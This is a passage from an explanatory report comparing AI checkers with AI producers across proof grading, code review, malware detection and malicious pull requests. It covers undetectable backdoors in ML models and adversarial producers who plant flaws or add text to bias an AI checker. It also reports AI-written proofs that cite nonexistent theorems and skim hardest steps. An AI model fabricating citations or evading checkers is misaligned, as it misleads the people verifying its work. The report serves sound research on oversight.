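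On one of the three collections, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the two leading models scored with ordinary prompts. The share of proofs on which its verdicts agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The panel helped all four smaller models, although the researchers had tuned it on only one of them. The smaller models evidently fell short in large part because they lacked a good way to look for errors, rather than the mathematical ability to recognize them.

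This favors checkers weaker than the producer, at least on competition problems. But Naik and colleagues varied the strength of the checker, and a stronger producer might make errors that are harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues found when models checked final answers.

### Flawed proofs written to look right

The errors in those collections were accidental. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on errors that people had inserted on purpose. Their main set has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, many with subtle errors of this kind. Two experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7, and the study compared grades from a total of 20 models with expert grades like these.

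The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts 16 times as much as a grade one point off. The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76 and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

No model reached 0.70 on these solutions, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best score was 0.53. A supervisor judging new work usually has neither, and must work out what a correct proof would look like while grading the submitted one.

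The models tended to grade too generously. Ospanov and colleagues compared four models in more detail, using each model's most common grade from 16 attempts. Three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, even though they had the marking scheme, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave 0.6 too few.

Taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by only about 5% over a single grade. Some models improved much more when they first wrote an argument for each possible grade and then repeatedly judged how fair those arguments were. This method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.30 to 0.57 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.45 to 0.63, but barely changed DeepSeek's. It also needs a correct solution to compare with, so it can't yet be used on a new theorem.

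Comparing 0.53 with the 87.7% from Naik and colleagues doesn't show that planted flaws are much harder to catch than accidental ones, because the two studies used different problems and choosing one of eight grades is harder than deciding whether a proof is correct. Both scores could also overstate how well a grader would do against a producer who knows which errors that grader tends to miss.

### From competitions to research

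Competition proofs are a fair test of whether a model can follow a short, self-contained argument, but a poorer test of the other things a referee does. Research proofs can run to dozens of pages, depend on results in other papers, and use definitions that few people know well. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that their best results relied on reference solutions and marking schemes, which reviewers of new theorems don't have.

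Barkallah and colleagues tested the same checking method on both kinds of proof. A language model rewrites a proof as a series of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in plain language, and then checks each module separately. The method caught the mistake about numbers and their negatives because it checked the earlier result against what the later step needed. Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with asking a model to find errors in the original text.

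| Proofs | Checker | Share of known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written competition proofs | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 90% with either method |
| 100 research papers whose authors later corrected an error | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | Roughly 60% |
| 16 AI-written research proofs that experts had refereed | GPT-5.5, one run | 66% with modules, 54% without |

The move to research mathematics probably explains only part of the drop from 90% to 60%, because the errors in the published papers had escaped their authors and were therefore likely to be subtle. The checkers also reported several errors per paper that were not on the list, though some of these could be real errors that the authors never mentioned.

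The third row is more direct evidence about AI-written research, but it covers only 24 errors. About three quarters of the errors the checkers reported there matched ones the referees had found. Further runs hardly helped the model that read the original text. They raised the other method's recall only from 66% to 71%, so it kept missing most of the errors it had missed on the first run.

A small test in *SnapJudge* (2026) had a similar result for machine learning papers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the seriousness of the problems in 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. It rated 12 of the flawed proofs and two of the correct ones at 5 or higher out of 10. Rejecting every proof with such a rating would give a balanced accuracy of about 78%. If one proof in ten were flawed, only about a third of the rejected proofs would actually be flawed.

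When a model points to a specific error in a proof, an expert can often tell whether the error is real. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions. Two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three cases, the judge had compared the proof with a longer classic version and objected to a missing case that the statement didn't require. However, these proofs are elementary, and the result doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

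### Errors in AI-written research proofs

The best recent data on how often AI-written research proofs are wrong come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems that they have solved but not yet published. For Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, two or three experts refereed each of 39 solutions, without knowing which system had written it. Counting the final decisions gives:

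| Decision | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

Several of the 22 failed solutions were openly presented as incomplete and would not have fooled a reader, but others looked convincing. Referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out the routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

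False citations were another common problem. One solution relied on a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another solution cited a result as if it held at every point, when it holds only at almost every point. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

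A reader who knew only competition mathematics would struggle to catch either mistake, because the argument is valid if the cited result is real. An expert with the right paper can refute the first in minutes, but experts aren't always so quick. In one case, a solution cited a "fact" that isn't in the literature, and the referees spent a long time thinking about how to prove it. They debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions.

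Companies can misjudge their own models' proofs too. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that it initially thought its answer to one problem in the First Proof project's first batch was likely correct. It changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

The October release gave far more people a chance to look for errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

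Those 17 cases are about 2% of the manuscripts, far below the failure rate in First Proof. But OpenAI released results on only 372 of the about 4,000 problems it gave the model, while the systems in First Proof each faced ten problems chosen by someone else. The 2% is also a minimum, because it includes only errors found within four days. The quick withdrawal is a success for the checkers, but it provides little evidence about manuscripts that nobody has read closely.

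Producers are improving quickly. First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third batch on 14 October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems, two more than OpenAI's entry had solved in June. ProofCouncil, which First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists as combining models from three companies, solved nine. A system built on the downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none, and all of its submissions had major errors. This batch introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they didn't have a proof.

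No one has measured whether the errors that remain are becoming harder to find. The writing is improving more slowly than the mathematics. Even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its solutions, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Poor writing makes even a correct proof hard to check. In June, one referee rated a solution essentially flawless technically but found its arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

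## Code review and accidental bugs

Unlike a referee of a written proof, who can only think harder about a doubtful step, a programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it. Programmers automate this with tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test specifies exactly what should happen in one case, so persuasive writing can't make a wrong result pass. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Someone has to judge the rest by reading the code, which puts code somewhere between formal proofs and prose.

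### What tests leave to reading

SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software. An agent writes a patch, a set of code changes, and hidden tests check whether it works. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all the hidden ones. A new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the developers' own fix passed it. The auditor found such a test for 26.8% of the patches. The true share of faulty patches may be a little lower, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, or higher if the auditor missed some faults.

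Formal specifications nearly closed the gap. The new tests lowered agents' average pass rate by 27.0 points when the agents wrote their own specification in a structured but informal format, but by only 0.1 points with a formal specification. This is a strong result for checkers, although it doesn't resolve Wentworth's objection about the work of writing such specifications.

Tests can raise false alarms as well as miss flaws. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests that require something the task description never mentioned, and that may therefore reject a correct patch.

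Even a patch that works may not be good enough to use. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

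### Reviewing changes for vulnerabilities

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows the added and removed lines (the diff) and a short description. A reviewer reads it before the change is merged into the main program. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers would have caught real vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) at this stage.

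The SecPRBench benchmark contains 265 changes to nine large projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes introduced a vulnerability by accident, and a few were repairs that failed to remove one. To confirm most of the cases, the researchers ran the same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the later repair. For a change that introduced a flaw, the attack had to succeed on the second version and fail on the other two.

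Eight models each got the diff, the author's description and the rest of the project's code, with no hint about the flaw. They earned credit only for explaining its actual cause. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. The differences among these four were not statistically clear. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%.

All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have missed fewer than one flaw on average. The models may share blind spots, these flaws may be very hard, or the grading may have been too strict on them. Whatever the reason, adding reviewers soon stops helping. The three models with the highest recall found 238 flaws between them, and the other five added only four.

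In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different cause. One change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. Using the pointer after that can crash the program or cause worse problems. Four models reported that the program never released the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and three others reported a logic error.

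The models' warnings about a file are weak evidence of whether the flaw is there, though a developer who looked into a wrong warning might happen to find it. Yang and colleagues also had the models review versions in which developers had repaired the flaw. In 74.9% of those reviews, the models still reported a problem in one of the same files, which is higher than their 63.3% average recall on the flawed versions.

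### Easy flaws and contested ones

To see where the eight models differed, Yang and colleagues grouped the flaws for each model by how many of the other seven had found them. On easy flaws, which six or seven of the others found, every model except MiniMax M3 scored at least 90%. On contested flaws, which only one to three others found, the top four models scored between 48% and 57%, and the other four between 5% and 19%.

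Seven of the eight models would therefore score about the same on a benchmark made only of easy flaws, because they are all near the maximum. Such a benchmark would show little progress over time, even if reviewers were getting much better at finding harder flaws.

On average, the models found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of a reserved block of memory, but only 51.5% of logic errors. One likely reason is that the rules of memory safety are the same in every program, while a logic error is a departure from what a particular program should do, which the reviewer has to work out. The gap is partly due to V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, which was the hardest project overall and contained about a third of the logic errors. Outside V8 the gap was smaller, but every model still did worse on logic errors.

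Flaws were also harder to find when their cause was spread over several files. The models found 69.6% of flaws whose cause was in one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more.

A more thorough search found some of the 23 missed flaws. When Claude Opus 5.5 ran inside a security-review system from Anthropic, it found six of the 22 that the system finished reviewing. But the report for each of those six contained 14 to 32 findings, and somebody would have to read them all. A security tool from OpenAI instead lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing.

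SecPRBench doesn't measure how many of the reported problems are false alarms. Each model reviewed each change only once, and the judge was Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test. A second judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the non-empty reports, so favoritism probably isn't a large problem.

### Useful comments that miss the bug

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reviewer's comments identify a known bug and how often they are worth reading. They built 174 test cases from SWE-bench Verified by tracing each problem back to the pull request that caused it, then asked AI reviewers to review those pull requests.

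The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The two figures can differ this much because any sensible suggestion counts as useful. If a reviewer suggests four good improvements to a pull request but misses the bug that will crash the program, all four comments are useful, but the reviewer has found no bugs. A team that judged the tool by how often developers liked its comments could badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

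Differences between the studies make it hard to tell from these figures and SecPRBench's whether vulnerabilities are easier to find than ordinary bugs. Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, and half of their setups showed the model the diff only once, without the rest of the code. That restriction probably matters a lot, since Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. The SecPRBench models were also told to look for security flaws, and the two benchmarks use different programming languages and judges.

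The choice of judge alone can change the scores. Pereira and colleagues had three models grade the same comments. The models ranked the reviewers in largely the same order but gave them different scores, and GPT-5.4 rated all nine systems as more useful than the other two judges did.

The first version of the *CR-Bench* benchmark (2026) reported that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs also produced more noise. In the second version, having a model criticize and revise its own review improved both recall and usefulness for all four models tested. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the method, although the reviewers were still far from catching every bug.

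### Successive generations of reviewers

The best evidence on the trend comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). "Lights-off" refers to a future in which AI writes and reviews code with hardly any human supervision. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before the code was merged, and people found the other half later. The researchers ran successive models with the same tools and instructions, and counted a bug as caught if one of the model's first five comments identified it.

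| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs discovered later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |

The three Claude models span only about five months, from February to July 2026. The gain was larger on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is where an AI reviewer adds the most. A team that combined its human reviews with Opus 5's would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. OpenAI's models improved much more slowly over three versions.

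Part of Claude's improvement comes from writing more. Opus 4.6 made about 2.3 comments per review and Opus 5 about 6.3, so the newer model had more chances to mention the bug. When only the first comment is counted, recall rose from about 36% to 42%. Instructions to be more comprehensive raised Opus 4.8's recall from 58% to 64%, closing over two fifths of its gap with Opus 5. Like SecPRBench, CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show how much of the extra output was worth reading.

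In SecPRBench, with the same tools and effort setting, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed four that the older model found. It also improved by 24.4 points on logic errors, so the progress extended beyond flaws that break a general rule.

CRBugBench also tested some of the models on 800 bugs from two very large private projects at one company. The models scored up to 25.5% lower there, although newer models again did better. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained only a fifth of the gap in scores, and some of the rest may be because the models lacked knowledge about the company's software that they couldn't have learned in training.

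As with the vulnerabilities, the models usually looked in the right place. The six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews and reported something about it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code to check. Opus 5 did so more often than most, and in one case it installed developer tools and built a small test program to prove that a file was missing from the finished software.

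Some failures occurred because the models trusted what the code's author had written. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment and the pull request's description both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. In another case, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. These were honest mistakes, but a malicious author could write a misleading comment on purpose.

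Every model in these comparisons reviewed the same old changes, so the producer stayed fixed. The results show that checkers are improving quickly, but not whether they gain more than producers when both improve. A stronger producer might make fewer bugs but harder ones to find, as Zhou and colleagues found with answers to math problems.

There are small signs of this at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues compared reviews of human and AI code. Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by people, and 46% on those written entirely by AI. The reviewer found many known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But as its compute budget shrank, its recall fell faster on code written by a model. People and AI may work on different kinds of tasks, so this isn't a clean test either.

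### Fixing a bug and noticing it

The difference between finding a file and diagnosing its flaw has a parallel when agents write code. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 cases in which a developer's change passed its tests but caused a problem that somebody fixed typically about three months later. In one case, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognized separate Python installations. The new method relied on a marker file that one popular system, conda, doesn't create. The resulting failures surfaced 23 days later.

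In the Foresight-SWE benchmark, an agent gets the original task and no warning about the later problem. Across 11 models, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but they both completed the task and avoided the later problem in only 14.8% of cases, or about a quarter of the tasks they completed.

The difficulty of fixing the problems doesn't explain the low figure. Five of the models also received a description of each problem and the code as it stood just before the developers repaired it, and they fixed 91.2% of the problems. The same five had completed the original task and avoided the problem in 19.9% of cases. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the second figure requires both completing the task and avoiding the problem. But these models completed about 75% of the original tasks, so failure at the task explains only a small part of the difference.

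One case needed only a one-line fix. The task was to swap two steps in how a program builds an object. In the new order, the program would read an iterator twice, but a Python iterator can supply its values only once, so the second read would return nothing. All eleven models made this mistake.

So a producer can know how to fix a bug and still fail to notice it. Checkers, likewise, can confirm a reported flaw more easily than they can find one unaided. Foresight-SWE can't show whether people are any better at noticing problems, because it includes only problems that a human developer missed.

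Asking agents to think about unstated edge cases helped the stronger ones. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's foresight score from 18.4% to 31.6% and Claude Opus 5's from 24.5% to 32.6%, but lowered performance on the original tasks by about two points. Claude Sonnet 5 got worse when told to consider edge cases. When Opus 5 reviewed its own finished work, its foresight score rose to 35.8%, but its completion rate fell from 77.8% to 68.4% because some of its repairs broke working code.

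*Broken by Default* (2026) found a similar pattern. It used formal methods to prove that 89 AI-written programs were vulnerable, then asked the models that wrote them to review them. The models recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (78.7%). All of the programs were vulnerable, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms. Still, the models evidently had a good deal of security knowledge that they hadn't used while writing the code.

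The trend among producers is less clear. In Foresight-SWE, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1% and the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.6%, a difference of three tasks. Security looks better in *SPLASH* (2026), which found insecure code in 24% to 60% of working programs from openly available models but only 6% to 8% of those from two leading models. But about a third of the working solutions written by agents were insecure. More samples from the same model often don't help a checker spot the problem, because the model's other attempts at the task were also insecure in 86% of cases.

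### Reviewers stronger and weaker than the writer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and had each review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final program, either the original draft or a corrected version.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
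|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's work, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13. Most of the harm came from false alarms. A reviewer who could only comment would have done less damage, provided the writer ignored the bad advice. Running tests would probably have saved many of the working programs too.

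The stronger model greatly improved the weaker model's drafts, but the results were no better than the stronger model's own unreviewed work. On short problems like these, a strong reviewer may just be solving the problem again. If so, the improvement is little evidence that a supervisor could check a model stronger than any available reviewer. GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts are more encouraging because they raised its score by 12.9 points without help from a better programmer.

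### When attackers look for the same flaws

A model that can find vulnerabilities for reviewers can also find them for attackers. In April 2026, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit security flaws, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access so they could secure their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats finding and exploiting as separate skills. Finding a flaw means spotting the weak code, while exploiting it means working out exactly which inputs would let an attacker take advantage of it.

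Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on a combined index of about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's program came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the surge could have come from more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

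Skill at exploiting flaws also helps honest checkers, who can confirm a flaw by building a working attack. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why organizations saw fewer false alarms from Mythos Preview. With fewer false alarms to investigate, developers can spend more time on repairs.

Reviewers have the advantage of seeing new code before attackers do, but attackers can wait for a better model. Vulnerabilities like the 58 that GPT-6 Sol found and GPT-5.6 Sol missed would remain in software after a careful review with the older model, until someone checked again with the newer one. Defenders would have to recheck old code whenever a stronger model came out, and install the fixes before attackers ran the same search.

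A program has a finite number of flaws, though, so repeated searches can eventually leave few to find. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Still, 26 of the flaws in SecPRBench come from curl, which is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers fixed them only since January 2025.

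## Malware and deliberately planted flaws

Curl's developers wrote those flaws by accident. A malicious producer can choose both the flaw and its explanation so that a checker will miss the flaw. Writers of malware, software meant to harm the people who run it, have long competed with checkers in this way, and the best-known theoretical result about detecting malware dates from the 1980s.

### Why no program can identify every virus

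A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that examines any program and always correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone could then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
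4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. D is wrong about C whatever it answers, so no such detector can exist.

The argument resembles Turing's proof about halting, and in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans uses Turing's result to show that perfect virus detection is impossible. Suppose someone takes any program, makes sure that it can't infect anything itself, and adds an infection step at the end. The result is a virus only if the original program halts, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. Evans notes that similar arguments apply to any interesting type of behavior, malicious or not. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such results and list other malware problems that no algorithm can solve in every case, including detecting behavior that starts only when triggered.

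Cohen also pointed out that for any particular virus, someone can write a detector that catches it, and for any particular detector, someone can write a virus that it misses. If neither side can win permanently with a fixed program, a lot depends on which side can write its program after seeing the other's.

### Detectors that make mistakes

The theorem shows only that every detector gets some program wrong. Evans explains that a detector could still be right nearly all the time, and that companies that sell detectors weigh false alarms against missed viruses. Cohen had suggested the same compromise, accepting some of both errors to catch a large number of viruses.

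Another option is to watch a program while it runs and stop it when it tries to do something forbidden. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this could not work perfectly, since the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do. But somebody has to define what is forbidden and, as with the essay and the fridge, there is no complete specification. A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages could be malware, an ad blocker, or something the user knowingly accepted as a trade-off. Cohen's definition of a virus would include a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

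A third option is to allow only approved software, the strictest form of the checker's right to refuse. Unknown programs won't run, so nobody has to decide whether they are malicious. Users lose some useful programs, and somebody still has to check the approved ones every time they change.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer who controls the randomness used in training can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the finished model. Cohen's theorem allows for a detector that is nearly always right, but an efficient detector can do essentially no better than guess whether one of these models is clean. This protection depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*,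 proves that if an attacker can influence training only through the labels on the data, a defender with enough examples can work out what triggers the backdoor. The proof doesn't settle whether a defender without examples could tell that a backdoor exists.

### How malware classifiers age

Many detectors are classifiers, which learn from files that people have labeled as malicious or harmless. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained one on 2.6 million files that first appeared over a year, then tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 94.5% of the malware, so it still worked well on files up to three months newer than its training data.

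The classifier did worse on 2,709 files from malware families that were absent from the training data, and on 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The score in the table is roughly the share of flagged files that are malicious, averaged over settings that catch more and more of the malware. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of all files that are malicious.

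| Malicious files in the test | Malicious share of all files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Files that every product first missed | 2.0% | 0.57 |

The base-rate effect explains some of the drop from the first row. But the classifier scored much better in the second row than in the third, although malware was even rarer in the second. Files that had evaded existing detectors were therefore harder for a new detector too. They were harder than files that were merely unfamiliar, even though many of them dated from the same weeks as the training data.

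The labels also came from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as harmless if no product flagged it at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware that every product still missed would have counted as harmless, so the test can't measure the most successful attacks.

The decline is much steeper over several years. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four kinds of classifier on the apps from 2013 and 2014. The table gives the range of their average results.

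| Period of the test apps | Malware missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 2–5% | 3–4% |
| 2016–17 | 51–56% | 2–5% |
| 2018–25 | 64–70% | 1–2% |

The false-alarm rate stayed low while the classifiers lost most of their recall. A user who noticed only false alarms might have thought the classifiers were improving.

Malware authors caused only part of this decline. Android and the habits of honest developers changed too, and results varied widely from year to year. On an older collection of apps, the same kinds of classifier missed 20–28% of malware at first and 44–57% later, a smaller increase.

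These classifiers stayed fixed while producers kept changing their malware, which should be the worst case for a checker. Companies can retrain their classifiers, and the 12-week result suggests that one retrained every few months could keep up with new versions of known malware, though less well with new families and files built to evade detection.

### Project Ire on ordinary and difficult files

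A human expert can often classify an unfamiliar file by reverse engineering it, which means working out what it does from the finished program. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an AI agent that does this without any information about where the file came from. The agent examines the program's functions one by one and records the evidence for its verdict for people to review.

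Microsoft published two tests in 2025. The first used publicly available Windows drivers, small programs that let the operating system work with devices. The second used nearly 4,000 files queued for human experts, none of which the company's other automated tools could classify.

| Files | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% |
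| Difficult files | 26% | 4% | 89% |

The agent's balanced accuracy was about 90% on the drivers and 61% on the difficult files. The second result is better than it looks, because the other tools had missed all the malware the agent caught there. But the agent still missed about three quarters of the malware in the difficult files, where a second line of defense was most needed.

The 89% also depends on what share of the files was malicious. The three figures together imply that about 55% of the difficult files were. If only 1 in 100 had been malicious, about 6% of the flags would have been correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

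Microsoft says that malware classification has no automatic way to confirm a verdict. A working attack can confirm a vulnerability, but a file's behavior may not reveal its purpose. For example, both malware and legitimate software may include protections against reverse engineering. Experts therefore make the final judgment, but they get tired and don't all work in the same way.

A later case shows how long detection can take. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reports that on 28 May 2026, only one of 72 security products flagged a malicious file. A week later, seven of 70 did. Project Ire, Microsoft's AI agent, judged the file malicious in a single run. Microsoft chose this file because its behavior matched a published description of known malware, so the case doesn't show how often the agent beats other products. Microsoft also warns that text inside a file, such as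 suggestive names, can bias an AI system's verdict. A producer can therefore try to bias such a checker by adding text, which isn't possible with the kernel that checks a formal proof.

### Malware written with AI

Attackers also use AI. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI to change themselves and hide from defenders. *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (SC Media, 2026) describes a June 2026 attack in which an intruder logged in with stolen credentials and used an AI-written script to survey the victim's network. The security company Huntress recovered the script and recognized signs of AI authorship, such as a placeholder left in the code.

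The script was unique, though not especially sophisticated. Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns from earlier malware, and a program written for a single attack has no earlier copies to match. SC Media concludes that defenders need to look for malicious behavior instead. The rest of this attack followed a familiar pattern, which gave defenders other signs to notice.

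So far, AI seems to have sped up malware writing more than it has helped attackers succeed. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a study in which Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 AI-linked malware samples and found that only 12 (3%) had reached computers in real use. In Unit 42's own account, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) writes that existing behavioral detection stops AI-written code before it runs.

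Palo Alto Networks sells such detection, and the study could count only malware that somebody had found and linked to AI, so the best-hidden samples are the least likely to be included. Even if the success rate stayed at 3%, attackers who tried ten times as many samples would have ten times as many successes.

### Blocking a change without finding the flaw

An attacker can also try to plant a flaw in trusted software by proposing a change that looks useful. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI reviewers that block such a change can identify what is wrong with it. Its benchmark, MalPR-Bench, has 89 malicious changes and 50 sound ones. For each malicious change, the researchers specified in advance which flaw a reviewer had to identify.

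In one real case, a change let users supply the identifier of a saved run. Existing code elsewhere looked up the run without checking that it belonged to the user's current project, so one project's users could access another's data. A reviewer blocked the change, but for an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. Fixing only that problem would have left the serious flaw in place, and the reviewer might then have approved the change.

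Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 malicious changes. The table gives PRGuard's results with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Type of flaw | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code (17) | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Missing safeguard (14) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

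A missing safeguard is hard to diagnose because there is no faulty line to point to. The reviewer has to know that a check belongs there, perhaps because similar code elsewhere has one. CodeRabbit also named none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files.

However, the comparison favors PRGuard, which had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws while running on a different model. CodeRabbit named only four of those 12, and six of its eight blocks without a correct diagnosis were also among the 12. On the other 19 flaws, the two systems each named 12. Blocking for the wrong reason clearly happens, but 31 cases chosen this way can't show how common it is.

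In 37 of the malicious changes, the researchers had removed a safeguard, so the deletion was visible in the diff. PRGuard identified the flaw in all 37, but with GPT-5.5 it blocked only 26 because it didn't have enough evidence to confirm the other 11. Seven other changes left out part of a security fix, and PRGuard identified only three of those flaws with either of the two models.

These results resemble those for accidental vulnerabilities, where reviewers often reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. Blocking a change without diagnosing the flaw still keeps the flaw out for the time being, but it is much less useful against an attacker who can fix the reported problem and resubmit the change with the flaw intact.

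### Persuasive descriptions

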